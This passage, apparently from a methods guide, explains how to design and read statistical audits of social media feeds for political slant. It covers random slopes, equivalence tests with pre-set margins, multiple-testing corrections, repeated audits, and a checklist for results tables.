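*Why You Should Always Include a Random Slope for the Lower-Level Variable* (Heisig and Schaeffer, 2019) examines models of this kind, in which an effect measured within units (here, accounts) depends on a characteristic of the units. Heisig and Schaeffer found that leaving out the random slope usually makes results look far more certain than they are.

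If the midterm model had no such slope, 0.014 describes how precisely the audit measured the average shift in those five left-leaning accounts, but not how much the shift would vary in five others. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.15. If the true effect varied between accounts with a standard deviation of 0.10, an interval calculated from the five account averages would run from about −0.01 to 0.25. The variation could be much smaller. Publishing the average shift for each of the 18 accounts would show whether nearly all of them moved to the right.

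An auditor with a limited budget may gain more from adding accounts than from adding visits per account. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) describes the choice of sample size as a trade-off between complexity, precision and cost. Suppose the effect of ranking has a standard deviation of 0.05 between accounts and 0.2 between visits by the same account, and that visits are independent. With 18 accounts and 48 visits each, the smallest detectable slant is 0.038. Doubling the visits per account lowers it only to 0.036, while doubling the accounts lowers it to 0.027.

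### "No significant slant" and "negligible slant"

Lakens (2017) warns in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often treat a non-significant result as proof that an effect is absent. An audit can fail to find a slant because the slant is tiny or because the audit is too small. The TikTok researchers avoided this mistake. They found no significant gap in reach, but added that on their two main topics they could rule out only large gaps, in which an account on the favoured side would have greater reach than one on the other side in about three quarters of pairings.

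An auditor can use an equivalence test to show that a slant is negligible. The auditor first sets a margin, such as 0.05, and then tests whether the data rule out a slant of 0.05 or more in either direction. At the 5% significance level, this means checking whether the entire 90% confidence interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, use this approach to audit insurance prices and allow three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. Applied to four hypothetical feed audits with a margin of 0.05, it gives:

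| Estimated slant | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.025 | −0.02 to 0.06 | No | Insufficient information |
| 0.00 | 0.010 | −0.02 to 0.02 | No | Pass |
| 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Yes | Pass |
| 0.12 | 0.025 | 0.08 to 0.16 | Yes | Fail |

Neither audit in the first two rows found a significant slant, but only one of them supports the claim that the feed is close to its baseline. The slant in the third row is real but within the margin.

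Equivalence tests need a lot of data. With the 16 effective days of the worked example, a bot with no slant would pass only about 28% of the time. To give that bot an 80% chance of passing, the auditor would need about 34 effective days, or roughly ten months of recording.

### Who should set the margin

Statistics cannot determine how much slant is acceptable. A platform would benefit from a wide margin of tolerated slant, which makes the audit easier to pass, and its critics would benefit from a narrow one. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, note that the tolerable level depends on the legal, ethical or practical context. They also distinguish certifying a violation, where the main concern is false accusations, from screening for possible violations, where the main concern is missed cases. A regulator deciding on a fine should demand stronger evidence than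 a researcher deciding which platform to examine next.

An auditor could look for the smallest change in a feed that affects its readers. *Making 'null effects' informative* cites a similar margin from medicine, 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale of back pain, because that is the point at which patients say they feel slightly better. For feeds, the smallest change that matters may be quite small. In the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, ranking raised the conservative share of political posts by only 2.5 percentage points, yet some political views moved to the right. Other changes in the feed may have caused that shift, but the result is a reason not to assume that a few points are harmless.

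Researchers without such evidence sometimes use a convention. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* found no substantive basis for a margin and used a d of 0.10. This would be a poor choice for feeds because the margin would depend on how noisy the daily scores are. When repeating an earlier study, researchers can use the effect that the original had a 33% chance of detecting, as *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited* does. In the worked example, that effect would be 0.038. Such a margin helps to judge whether the original audit was large enough, but it is not based on what users would notice.

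For a legal audit, the regulator should set the margin publicly before anyone collects data, since neither the platform nor its critics can set it impartially. Independent researchers can set their own margin if they publish it in advance and report the full interval so that readers can apply a different margin.

### Many tests and repeated audits

The bot audit tested five groups with two scoring methods. If there were no slant and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.005, and seven of the ten results still pass. But it doesn't correct for correlation between days. If the day-to-day correlation were 0.8 in every group, each test statistic would shrink to a third of its published value, and only the two results that Chen and colleagues singled out for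 their size would pass: the *Breitbart* bots by hashtags and the *USA Today* bots by links.

Auditors also have to decide which tests to include when they correct for multiple testing. Ibrahim and Girmay found that videos opposing Trump or supporting Palestinians drew more reactions per view. Both results were significant when they corrected for the three tests of that outcome, but not when they corrected for all nine tests in their plan. They had chosen the first correction in a preregistration, a dated plan they fixed before running any tests, so readers know they did not choose it for its result. They also tried 24 defensible combinations of unit, outcome and language, and 19 gave a significant difference. A preregistration for a timeline audit should fix the baseline, scoring method, feed depth, unit of analysis, margin and treatment of data from suspended accounts.

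Repeating an audit soon after the first helps to measure noise, and repeating it later can show whether the platform has changed. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues did both in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). They also ran pairs of bots that behaved identically, so any difference between the two feeds in a pair was noise. Repeats within their own study agreed, but their results differed from those of audits several years older. They found that watching a video for longer had the strongest effect on recommendations, whereas one of the earlier audits had found that following an account did. Part of the difference may come from the method, because TikTok may have ignored some of the bots' likes and follows.

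Detecting a change in slant takes more data than detecting a slant of the same size. If two separate audits can each detect a slant as small as 0.07, comparing them can detect a change as small as about 0.10. Suppose the first measures 0.06 and the second 0.04, each with a standard error of 0.025. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the drop of 0.02 is well within sampling error and does not show that the platform became more neutral.

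### A checklist for reading a results table

1. Find the number of accounts in each political group, and how many the auditor lost.
2. Check whether the standard error allows for similar days and for differences between accounts.
3. Convert the slant into posts per hundred, and note what share of posts had a score.
4. Multiply the standard error by 2.8 to get the smallest slant the audit would usually have found.
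5. If the auditor reports no slant, look for a margin and check that the 90% interval lies inside it.
6. Count the tests, including any that appear only in an appendix, and compare them with the preregistration.
7. Look for results by account, in case one or two accounts produced the average.
8. Note the dates of the data and whether anyone has repeated the audit since.
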